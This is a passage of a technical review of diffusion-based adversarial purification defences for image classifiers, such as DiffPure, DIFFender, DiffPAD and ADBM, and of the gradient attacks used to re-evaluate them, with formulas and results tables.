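Perturbations computed for one draw of the noise are almost useless against another. When Liu and Wei used one fixed draw for the attack and a different one for the test, accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is close to the accuracy on clean images. The perturbations for two draws had a correlation of only 0.08. When the attack averaged gradients over 15 draws, the correlation between its perturbation and the one for the test draw rose to only 0.17.

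Liu and Wei varied the noise and the input separately, and found that the noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as changes to the input within the attack budget.

They call the accuracy under fixed noise the purifier's genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, meaning that harmful perturbations exist but the attacker's gradients don't lead to them. That claim is too strong when the defender draws new noise for every image, because the attacker then has to find one perturbation that works on most draws. Nobody has shown that such a perturbation exists for every image that fails under a known draw. An attacker who can predict the noise can always do at least as well as one who can't, so the 23.7% is better read as an estimate of the worst case, and the 59.3% as an upper limit that a better search could lower. The lower figure is the relevant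 one for a defender who reuses the same seed.

Some protection remains even when the attacker knows the noise, which Liu and Wei attribute to compression. With the noise fixed, the purifier maps slightly altered copies of an image close to where it maps the clean image. They define the compression rate as the distance between two purified images divided by the distance between the inputs. At 100 steps, this rate averaged 0.231 on CIFAR-10, so purification shrinks a change of 8 grey levels to about 2 before it reaches the classifier.

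If this explains the remaining robustness, that robustness should be predictable without attacking the purifier. For each purified clean image, Liu and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fools the bare classifier. They then counted the images for which this perturbation was larger than the compressed attack.

| Purifier, CIFAR-10, 100 steps | Compression rate | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
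| Noising and random denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random denoising only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Noising and deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions put the three purifiers in the right order. They are 2.3 and 6.0 points too high for the two that denoise randomly, perhaps because the compression rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less. On ImageNet the prediction is 42.2%, but what appears to be the same type of purifier kept only 29.5% in the test with fixed noise, so the agreement on CIFAR-10 may not carry over. The second row also shows that this kind of protection doesn't need the noising stage, although DiffPure's rationale is based on it. Leaving that stage out raised accuracy under known noise by 11 points.

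The one-dimensional example that Nie and colleagues used to check their gradients shows which changes the purifier compresses. If clean data vary along some direction with standard deviation σ, the share of a small change that survives both noising and denoising is

σ²α / (1 − α + σ²α)

At t* = 0.1, the purifier keeps 8% of a change along a direction with σ = 0.1 and 90% along one with σ = 1. Natural images vary little in most fine, pixel-by-pixel patterns, so the purifier removes such patterns as noise. It keeps most of a change to large shapes or areas of light and dark, because natural images vary a great deal in these.

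## Why purification leaves patches in place, and defences that repaint them

*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that DiffPure failed to remove adversarial patches. In the paper's example pictures, the patch is still visible at a diffusion time t* of 0.15 or 0.5, and the rest of the scene has lost its overall structure at 0.7 or 0.9. The paper concludes that no setting removes the patch and still preserves what the image shows.

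### Why noise that hides the patch also hides the object

At DiffPure's ImageNet setting, t* = 0.15, noising reduces the image's contrast to 0.89 of its original value and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.46, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. Changing a pixel by half its range, or 1.0 on this scale, leaves a shift of 0.89 after noising, about 1.9 times the noise's standard deviation. Changing it by 4/255 of its range leaves a shift of only 0.06 times the standard deviation.

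The next table extends the calculation to the other settings that Kang and colleagues illustrate, assuming the same noise schedule as DiffPure's.

| t* | Contrast left | Shift of a patch pixel, relative to the noise | Result in the example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 1.9 | Patch remains |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.29 | Patch remains |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Scene lost |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Scene lost |

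For noise to hide a patch pixel as thoroughly as it hides a 4/255 change in DiffPure, the diffusion time t* would have to be about 0.75, which leaves the image with 6% of its contrast. The object loses contrast at the same rate as the patch, and its edges and shading span a similar range of values, so the noise hides them too.

The total over many pixels is just as unfavourable. At t* = 0.15, the KL divergence between an image and its attacked copy was about 274 for a full 4/255 attack. Shifting the 768 values of a single grid patch by half their range gives a divergence of about 1,420. The denoiser would have to be extremely effective to make up for this. In the one-dimensional example from the analysis of DiffPure, about 4% of a change in a fine pattern (σ = 0.1) survives at this setting, so a half-range shift would still leave four to five grey levels, slightly more than the whole budget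 of a 4/255 attack.

A patch can remain visible after purification but no longer fool the classifier. *DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind Patch-Fool) tested DiffPure against patches computed on the undefended classifier. Patches made with Brown and colleagues' method cut accuracy to 4.7% for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and to 0.5% for the transformer Swin-V2. With DiffPure, accuracy was 74.3% and 75.7%, within about two points of its level on clean images. Saving the image as a JPEG file worked about as well, which suggests that these patches depended on fine detail that almost any processing destroys.

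Kang and colleagues got a very different result when the attacker took the purifier into account. They used BPDA, which simplifies the gradient. Against Brown and colleagues' patches, accuracy with DiffPure was only 10.5% on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and 18.4% on Swin-S, a transformer. Against LaVAN patches, it was 15.2% and 26.2%, respectively.

BPDA is a weak attack on this kind of defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, so treating them as doing nothing gives a useful gradient, whereas a diffusion purifier alters even clean images substantially. DiffPure had kept 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with small ℓ∞ changes. The patch tests used different images and models, but a crude gradient is evidently much more effective when the attacker can change pixels freely.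 DiffPure's low scores against patches are upper limits, since a better gradient could reduce them further.

### How DIFFender finds and repaints a patch

Kang and colleagues found a use for the purifier's failure to remove patches. When they repeatedly denoised the same image at an intermediate noise level, the scene stayed much the same each time, but the content inside the patch changed. They call this adversarial anomaly perception. They suggest it happens because the diffusion model has learned the distribution of natural images, and a patch is either far more intricate than anything in that distribution or a sticker in a place where it makes no sense.

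Their defence, DIFFender, uses this disagreement to locate the patch. It is built on Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that takes a text prompt and works on a compressed version of the image. The defence adds noise with t* = 0.5, then estimates the clean image in a single step, since full denoising would be slow. It makes one estimate with a prompt such as "adversarial" and one with no text, and repeats the pair three times to average out the randomness. The mask M̂ marks the places where the estimates differ most:

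M̂ = 1 where (1/3) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ| > θ, and 0 elsewhere

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the estimates with and without the prompt, and θ is a threshold. In an extended version of the paper, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) add that the defence computes the differences on the compressed images and sums them over channels. It then smooths the mask and enlarges it slightly so that no rim of the patch is left.

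A second pass repaints the masked region using the full series of denoising steps. The model receives the image, the mask and another prompt, such as "clean", and generates content that fits the surroundings. This pass is slow, but a user can skip it when the first pass finds no patch.

Choosing good words for the two prompts is guesswork, so Kang and colleagues replaced each prompt with 16 vectors that they could adjust by gradient descent. They needed only a few attacked images (eight-shot tuning), all from one type of attack, and left the diffusion model itself unchanged. The loss has three parts:

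L = L_CE(M, M̂) + |xᵣ − x| + d(xᵣ, x)

The cross-entropy L_CE compares the estimated mask with the true one. The next term is the pixel difference between the repainted image xᵣ and the clean image x, and d is the difference between the classifier's internal features for the two images.

Prompt tuning mainly improves localisation. Against Brown and colleagues' patches on Inception-v3, DIFFender had 76.4% accuracy with empty prompts and only slightly more, 77.9%, with the words "adversarial" and "clean". Tuned prompts reached 88.3%, but only 76.2% when the loss had no mask term, which is no better than empty prompts. The result with empty prompts also supports the idea behind the defence, because without text to guide either estimate, the differences between them presumably come from the random noise alone, and these were enough to find many patches.

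### Results on classifiers, faces and printed patches

Kang and colleagues ran their main tests on 512 ImageNet images that the classifier labelled correctly, with patches covering 5% of each image. The attacks using LaVAN and Brown and colleagues' method were adaptive, with 100 steps of BPDA. GDPA, which also optimises the patch's position, and RHDE, which searches for the most harmful place to put a natural-looking sticker, were not adaptive. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

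| Classifier | Defence | No attack | Brown and colleagues | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 | 39.8 |
| Inception-v3 | DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 73.8 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | DIFFender | 83.6 | 83.2 | 55.9 | 76.2 | 53.5 |
| Swin-S | None | 100.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 78.1 | 51.6 |
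| Swin-S | DIFFender | 93.8 | 94.5 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 70.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 100.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 76.2 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DIFFender | 91.0 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 68.0 |

DIFFender works better with the two transformers, most clearly against LaVAN, where both keep over 85% accuracy. Kang and colleagues tuned the prompts on Inception-v3 and reused them for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so tuning does not explain why ViT-B/16 did better than ResNet-50. Transformers may do better partly because a badly repainted region resembles natural corruption, which Gu and colleagues found they handle better than convolutional networks do.

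Finding the patch matters more than repainting it well. When Kang and colleagues set the masked region to zero instead of repainting it, accuracy under attack fell by 1.2 to 5.5 points on Inception-v3 and Swin-S. Accuracy on images without a patch fell by about five points, so the mask evidently covers useful parts of some of them.

The defence works less well against large patches and natural-looking ones. On Inception-v3, accuracy against Brown and colleagues' patches was between 86% and 88% when they covered 0.5% to 5% of the image, but fell to 70.5% at 10% and 56.6% at 15%. Accuracy against RHDE stickers was only 53.5%, compared with 39.8% without a defence. These stickers look like ordinary image content, so the model's outputs are likely to differ less from one another where the stickers are.

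Kang and colleagues applied the same defence to face recognition without tuning it for faces. On LFW, a set of photos of well-known people, it raised the FaceNet model's accuracy from 56.3% to 81.1% under the GDPA attack and from 42.8% to 60.7% under the RHDE attack. It did not lower accuracy on clean images. They also computed patches digitally and stuck them on real objects from ten categories. Each condition below covers 256 frames, classified by Inception-v3. Jedi is an earlier defence that looks for regions with unusually high entropy.

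| Camera position | No defence | Jedi | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the object | 28.9% | 61.7% | 80.9% |
| Turned sideways by up to 15° | 34.8% | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Turned sideways by up to 30° | 41.8% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Tilted up or down by up to 15° | 36.7% | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| Varying distance | 35.9% | 62.1% | 73.8% |

The improvement largely persists as the view changes. However, the frames show only ten kinds of object, so they are far from independent samples, and the printed patches were designed without taking the defence into account.

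A defence that repaints patches is limited by how well its diffusion model can reproduce the kind of image being repainted. Wei and colleagues extended DIFFender to infrared images of pedestrians, which form only a small part of Stable Diffusion's training data. Without adaptation, the defence made the detector YOLOv3 miss people in 42.2% of clean images. After they added a learned token for the infrared style and two further losses, that figure fell to 7.0%, and the success rates of two infrared patch attacks fell from 84.4% to 14.8% and from 89.1% to 10.2%.

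*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an independent comparison, was less favourable to DIFFender. It tested nine empirical defences on 11 detectors, using patches meant to hide people. With no defence, average precision for people was 30.74 out of 100. DIFFender raised it to 56.23, the lowest result of the nine, while the best defence, NutNet, reached 76.53. DIFFender also scored below Jedi and SAC (a network trained to segment patches), which it had beaten in Kang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet classifiers. Against GNAP, a type of natural-looking patch, DIFFender lowered average precision from 73.48 to 67.51.

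DIFFender's weak point seems to be locating the patch. Under several attacks, the overlap between its mask and the true patch was about 8% to 14%, measured as intersection divided by union. These results suggest that the defence generalises less well than the tests on single-object images implied. They don't contradict the earlier results, because street scenes contain more objects than a typical ImageNet photograph and the patches differ too.

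### How DiffPAD estimates the patch's size and position

DiffPAD (WACV 2025) needs no text prompts or tuning of the diffusion model. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, then uses a diffusion model to restore the original resolution, with the small image as a guide. Shrinking removes the patch's fine patterns, and the model replaces them with more natural ones, so the restored image differs most from the input inside the patch.

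To estimate the patch's area, the defence counts the pixels whose difference exceeds a threshold τ. A fixed threshold would miscount, because the restoration changes some images more than others, so τ rises with the average error E of the whole image:

τ = 0.066 E + 14.90

For instance, an average error of 200 gives a threshold of about 28. The number of pixels above τ is the estimated area, which sets the side length of a square window. The defence slides this window over a second map, made with a lower fixed threshold of 9, and picks the position with the most marked pixels. If E is below 62, it treats the image as clean and changes nothing.

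Fu and colleagues motivate the linear rule with a theorem adapted from DiffPure's error bound. The first term of that bound is ‖δ‖, the size of the attacker's change. They replace it with ε|A|, where |A| is the number of pixels in the patch and ε is the maximum change to each pixel.

The new bound rises linearly with the patch's area, but the actual error may not. A change to |A| pixels has length at most ε√|A|, so for a patch covering 5% of a 256 × 256 image, the bound's first term is about 57 times larger than necessary. Experiments provide better support. For patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, made by two attacks on two classifiers, Fu and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave the most accurate area for each image. The best thresholds rose roughly linearly with the average error.

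The last stage repaints the window in the original image, so the rest of the picture doesn't suffer from the shrinking. At every denoising step, the model's current estimate x̂₀ of the clean image is combined with the known pixels y:

x̃₀ = (M y + η x̂₀) / (M + η)

M is 1 outside the window and 0 inside it, and η is very small. The result is therefore almost exactly y outside the window and x̂₀ inside it. The known surroundings thus constrain what the model paints in the window, and no prompt is needed.

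### DiffPAD's results and cost

Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images with patches computed on the undefended classifier. For each model, the table compares it with the better of two specialised defences, which was Jedi on ConvNeXt and SAC on Swin-V2.

| Classifier | Defence | No attack | Brown and colleagues | LaVAN | GDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 83.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 77.1% |
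| ConvNeXt | Jedi | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt | DiffPAD | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Swin-V2 | None | 83.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| Swin-V2 | SAC | 81.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Swin-V2 | DiffPAD | 81.7% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 80.1% |

DiffPAD recovers almost all the accuracy lost to the attacks, but so do competing defences, and its lead of at most two points is small for a test of this size. It locates patches accurately, with an overlap of 80% to 87% between the estimated and true patch. As with DIFFender, most of the recovered accuracy comes from localisation. Leaving the window blank instead of repainting it lowered accuracy by about two points on ConvNeXt. On Swin-V2, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points under one attack and raised it by 0.7 under the other, so repainting made no clear difference to the transformer.

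For face recognition, Fu and colleagues switched to a diffusion model trained on faces and showed repaired photographs that the VGG16 network again identified correctly. They did not report accuracy on a larger set of photographs.

DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds for a 256 × 256 image, compared with 8.59 seconds for DiffPure and about 0.3 seconds for SAC and Jedi. Fu and colleagues say DiffPAD needs less computation than DIFFender because it generates two images, while DIFFender generates at least four. But DIFFender's localisation uses six single-step estimates, whereas DiffPAD runs its network 20 times to locate the patch and 20 times to repaint it. Fu and colleagues don't report a time for DIFFender, so it is unclear which is faster.

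The method assumes one patch that fits inside a square. Fu and colleagues mention adversarial spectacle frames as a case it may not handle. An attacker could also use two small patches far apart, since a single window can cover only one.

### The adaptive attacks left out localisation

Both groups tested their defences with BPDA on Inception-v3.

| Defence | No attack | Adaptive, Brown and colleagues | Adaptive, LaVAN |
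|---|---|---|---|
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% |
| DiffPAD | 94.1% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The two papers used different attacks. Fu and colleagues assumed that the defence returns the clean input, so their gradient skipped localisation and repainting. Kang and colleagues also approximated the gradient of the diffusion model, but added a straight-through estimator, which lets a gradient pass through the threshold that produces the mask. Their attacker may therefore have learned a little about how to avoid the mask, while the attacker in the DiffPAD test could learn nothing about it. Fu and colleagues copied DIFFender's figures from its original paper. They attribute DiffPAD's 16-point lead under LaVAN to better localisation, but a weaker attack on DiffPAD could explain some of it.

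Skipping these stages is a serious omission when the defence repaints. Once DiffPAD has found the patch, it discards the patch's pixels, so the classifier never receives them. An attacker using the approximate gradient still changes those pixels as though the classifier received them. To succeed, the attacker needs a patch that the defence fails to locate, and this gradient contains no information about how to make one.

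Neither group tested Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool, which use patches the size of a single grid patch. At that size, Kang and colleagues tested only a convolutional network. DiffPAD's localisation tests used patches no smaller than 3% of the image, and its first step would shrink a 16 × 16 pixel patch to 4 × 4.

Zheng and colleagues ran their own adaptive attacks on detectors and found that these weakened DIFFender less than NutNet. They attribute this to the diffusion model's randomness, which makes the attack harder to optimise. Liu and Wei's experiments with fixed noise showed that much of DiffPure's apparent robustness came from such randomness, so DIFFender's advantage may also be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

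### Faint patches escape both defences

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) defeated both defences without using their gradients. Zhang also helped develop DiffPAD. The attack starts from the image's own pixels and picks a spot that matters to the classifier but has enough texture to hide changes. It alters brightness while preserving colour, and its loss penalises changes that people would notice. In a study, 28 participants picked out the attacked image only 4.2% of the time.

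Dutta and Zhang computed 84 × 84 pixel patches, which covered 14% of each image, on an undefended ResNet-50 and then applied the defences. The table shows how often the defended classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, "toaster".

| Patch | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| LaVAN | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| GDPA | 57.0% | 52.1% |
| PGD inside the patch, at most 16/255 | 95.7% | 92.1% |
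| IAP | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Size accounts for some of this, since even conspicuous patches succeeded on at least a third of the images, and DIFFender had already struggled with patches of 15%. But all five patches had a similar area, and the faint ones succeeded far more often. Limiting the change to 16 grey levels normally makes an attacker's task harder, but here it almost tripled the success rate compared with Brown and colleagues' patches. Both defences rely on the patch looking different from its surroundings, and a faint patch looks much like them.

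Unlike repainting, whole-image purification works better against faint changes across the image than against strong changes confined to a patch. At t* = 0.15, a change of 16/255 leaves a shift of about a quarter of the noise, compared with 1.9 times the noise for a half-range change. When Fu and colleagues tested faint whole-image changes computed without regard to the defence, DiffPure kept about 65% accuracy. DiffPAD's shrink-and-restore stage kept 50% to 53% on its own, but the full defence uses the restored image only to locate the patch and then discards it. Purifying the image as well as repainting any patch might therefore stop more attacks, but it would reduce accuracy on clean images, as DiffPure does. Neither DIFFender nor DiffPAD does both.

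*DisPatch* (2025), a related diffusion defence for object detectors, tests an attack that comes closer to targeting the repair itself. The attacker adds a loss term that rewards a patch for keeping its pattern after the diffusion model has regenerated it. These patches still failed against the defence and were much weaker against an undefended YOLOv3, which scored 0.761 out of 1. Surviving regeneration and fooling the detector seem to conflict, at least for the attacks tested.

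No attack published by December 2026 appears to pass full gradients through the localisation and repainting stages of DIFFender or DiffPAD. Such an attack would need smooth substitutes for the pixel count and the window search, which have no useful gradients of their own. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, because DiffPAD runs its diffusion network only about 40 times per image, and Nie and colleagues computed approximate gradients through the 150 steps of DiffPure.

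## The first re-evaluations of DiffPure

Researchers have tested DiffPure much harder than the defences that repaint patches. In 2023 and 2024, three groups attacked it with better methods than Nie and colleagues had used, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 71% to about 46%. Later tests lowered it further. All of these tests used faint changes to the whole image, the kind of attack Nie and colleagues designed DiffPure to resist.

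### Why purification is hard to test

Computing a full gradient through the purifier takes a lot of memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores values from every denoising step. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), five steps of a diffusion model for 256 × 256 images take up to 25 GB. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, the 150 steps that DiffPure takes on ImageNet would need roughly 700 GB. The gradient can also shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control as it passes through thousands of network layers.

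Randomness causes separate problems for the attacker. A gradient from one run of the purifier partly reflects noise that will never recur, and averaging over 20 runs takes 20 times as much computation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that a purifier with noise in both stages lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew the noise in both. Randomness also makes an attack's success hard to measure because, as *Keep It Real* (2025) points out, the classifier sometimes mislabels an image after one run of the purifier but gets it right after most others.

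Any of these obstacles can make an attack fail and the defence look stronger than it is.

### Why BPDA suits simple filters but not diffusion purifiers

BPDA avoids the memory problem by leaving the purifier out of the gradient. The true gradient at the input is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient at the purified image and J is the purifier's derivative, but BPDA usually uses g alone. This works if a small increase in an input pixel raises the same output pixel by a similar amount.

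Diffusion purifiers, unlike simple filters, change even clean images a great deal, but this doesn't fully explain why BPDA fails on them, because a purifier could redraw an image and still pass on small changes faithfully. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) gives more direct evidence. It added random patterns of plus or minus 16 grey levels to an image, averaged ten purifications of each version, and recorded how every output value moved. Many values moved in the same direction whether the input had gone up or down. BPDA assumes that the output follows the input, so its gradient is wrong for these values. Stronger purifiers had more values that either behaved like this or barely moved.

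The study also compared attacks with a budget of 4/255 on 500 images, using a ResNet-50 classifier. For the last two columns of the table, the attacker computed the adversarial images on a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on other purifiers. Each figure is the share of images misclassified.

| Purifier tested | Attack on the classifier alone | BPDA | Gradients through the three-step purifier |
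|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| SSNI, a diffusion purifier that adapts the noise to each image | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

Replacing BPDA with real gradients quadruples the success rate against DiffPure. The comparison between rows is less informative because the attacker never ran BPDA on the filters, and the filters may be easier to defeat. SSNI also shows that BPDA can succeed against some diffusion purifiers.

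A more complex substitute for the purifier's gradient may not help. *Keep It Real* tried using a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, as the substitute on 100 images. Accuracy under attack was 69%, higher than without the U-Net. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), published in November, uses BPDA only for JPEG compression and passes exact gradients through every denoising step.

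### Lee and Kim's surrogate gradient

In 2023 most developers of purifiers still treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack. Lee and Kim challenged this in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They computed gradients through a shorter version of the purifier, which they called a surrogate process. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. In the deterministic version, one step takes an image from noise level t to any lower level s:

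xₛ = √αₛ · x̂₀ + √(1 − αₛ) · n, where x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · n) / √αₜ

Here n is the network's estimate of the noise in xₜ, and x̂₀ is the resulting estimate of the clean image. The step removes all the estimated noise, then puts a smaller amount back. Since s need not be close to t, an attacker can replace DiffPure's 100 steps on CIFAR-10 with, say, five jumps of 20. The attacker backpropagates through the short version, and the defender purifies the resulting image with the full one. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory. Using more steps strengthened the attack only slightly, and sometimes weakened it with more noise (t* = 0.2).

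The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255. All the attacks average over random draws.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| PGD, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |

Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method to approximate gradients. Replacing it with surrogate gradients lowers accuracy by 27.5 points under the same PGD attack. With surrogate gradients, PGD also lowers accuracy by 17 points more than AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained models.

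Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, found a similar gap with full gradients. They suggest that random fluctuations in the loss interfere with how AutoAttack adjusts its step size, which depends on its recent progress. But Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, ran AutoAttack's version of PGD with the same kind of step-size rule, and accuracy was 45.7%, against 43.5% under ordinary PGD. The step size is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. Which image the attack keeps may matter more. Du and colleagues kept the image with the highest loss, and found that the loss was much lower when an image was first misclassified than later in the attack. An attack that stops at the first error may therefore keep an image that was misclassified only by chance.

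Weak tests had also misled developers about which designs worked. GDMP, a purifier that steers its output towards the input image, kept 75.6% accuracy under BPDA but only 24.1% under PGD with surrogate gradients. Without the steering it kept 38.4%, so the steering had weakened the defence it was meant to improve. Nie and colleagues had reported that purification made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. Adding a purifier lowered one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

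They also proposed a purifier that repeats noising and denoising eight times, adding little noise in the first rounds. Its accuracy under attack was 55.8%, nine points higher than DiffPure's but about ten points lower than that of the best adversarially trained models of the same architecture. *NADD* (2026), a later purification defence, still uses their test.

### DiffAttack's intermediate loss and segment-wise gradients

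Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, a different group from the one behind DIFFender, tried to deal with vanishing gradients and memory use separately. For the first problem they added a loss at intermediate steps:

L = L_cls + λ · E[ w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ]

L_cls is the usual classification loss. xₜ is the image at noise level t while the purifier adds noise, x′ₜ is the image at the same level while it removes noise, and d is the distance between them. The average is over random times t with weights w(t), and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Maximising the second term makes the purifier reconstruct the image badly. This term's gradient from an early denoising step passes through only a few runs of the network to reach the input, so it is less likely to vanish. The attack worked best when the loss covered the whole process rather than only the first or last third.

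Kang, Song and Li support this loss with a theorem meant to show that a large distance between the two sets of images implies a large error in the diffusion model's score. The theorem bounds the total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1. For a full 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10, one term of the bound is already about 1.4, so the bound holds however accurate the score is, which leaves only experiments to support the loss.

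To save memory, the attack runs the purifier once and stores only the image after each step. It then works backwards from the last step. At each step, it loads the stored image, recomputes the step, multiplies the gradient by the step's derivative, and frees the memory. This is a form of gradient checkpointing. Unlike the adjoint method, it uses the exact images the purifier produced. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, while ordinary backpropagation couldn't reach 30 steps on the same graphics card.

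The table compares DiffPure's robust accuracy under DiffAttack with the figures from Nie and colleagues' adjoint attack.

| Images, classifier and budget | Adjoint attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 46.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, 8/255 | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, 4/255 | 44.39% | 31.25% |
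| ImageNet, DeiT-S, 4/255 | 43.18% | 32.81% |

In 2022, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training on ImageNet with all three classifiers. In these results, it is about ten points behind with ResNet-50 and slightly behind with DeiT-S. The differences between classifiers mean little, because every DiffAttack figure is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that the test used only 128 images.

Du and colleagues later found two problems with the CIFAR-10 result. When they purified DiffAttack's images again with fresh noise, the classifier got 55.5% right, not 46.9%, so some of the attack's successes had evidently depended on one unlucky draw of noise. They also report that the published code still used the adjoint method against DiffPure, so this part of the test lacked the exact gradients that the algorithm is supposed to provide. The attack was therefore weaker than it looked, although DiffPure's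 real robustness turned out to be no higher than the original figure.

### Full gradients with enough steps and draws

Li and colleagues combined full gradients from checkpointing with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step. Against DiffPure's 100 denoising steps, this means running the diffusion network 400,000 times for a single image. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy with WideResNet-70-16. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% for this classifier, and Lee and Kim 51.13%. (Lee and Kim's better-known 46.84% is for the smaller WideResNet-28-10.)

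Doubling the number of steps or draws changed the result by less than half a percentage point. An earlier test with full gradients had left accuracy at 53.5%, but Li and colleagues say it used too few steps or draws. Correct gradients are therefore not enough if the attacker stops too soon or averages over too few draws.

Li and colleagues also found that a long denoising process doesn't make the defence more robust. Cutting deterministic denoising from 100 steps to one left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.2% and 41.4% respectively, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. A single step takes 0.06 seconds on a graphics card, while the original 100 take 4.4 seconds. The extra steps had mainly increased the computation needed to attack the defence. Adding more noise, by raising t* from 0.1 to 0.15, did increase robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0%, but it lowered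 clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

Du and colleagues compared the different gradients in one set of tests in 2026, using PGD on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10.

| Gradient used against DiffPure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| BPDA | 89.2% | 80.4% |
| Surrogate process | 80.0% | 50.4% |
| Full gradient | 88.8% | 43.5% |

The adjoint method is the least effective attack here, behind even BPDA, but its row comes from a smaller sample. The surrogate's clean accuracy is low because its test used fewer denoising steps. Relative to clean accuracy in the same test, the surrogate attack lowers accuracy by 30 points and the full gradient by 45. On 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, the full gradient left 24% accuracy, compared with 38.7% in Lee and Kim's test and the 40.9% first reported.

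### ADBM, a purifier trained on attacked images

Li and colleagues also proposed a replacement for DiffPure, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM). DiffPure's network learned to denoise clean images with noise added, but in use it receives attacked images with noise added. The two become similar only when there is enough noise to damage the picture. ADBM instead fine-tunes the network to lead from a noisy attacked image back to the clean one. If x is a clean image, δ the attacker's change and z random noise, the training image at time t is

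xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · z + bₜ · δ, with bₜ = α*(1 − αₜ) / (√αₜ (1 − α*))

where α* is the value of αₜ at the diffusion time t*. At t*, bₜ equals √α*, so xₜ is exactly what the purifier gets after noising an attacked image. At t = 0, bₜ is zero and only the clean image is left. In between, the attack fades out along with the noise. The network n minimises

E‖ z + (bₜ / √(1 − αₜ)) · δ − n(xₜ, t) ‖²

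An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict z alone. ADBM learns to predict z and the attack together, and so to remove both.

The training attacks come from three steps of PGD against the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Within each training step, the time and noise also stay fixed, which avoids averaging over many draws. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

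Li and colleagues prove that if the training loss were zero, a single denoising step would recover the clean image perfectly. But the loss can't reach zero, because more than one clean image could have produced the same noisy one. The bound also depends on the loss for attacks like those in training, and an attacker can look for an attack on which the trained network does worse.

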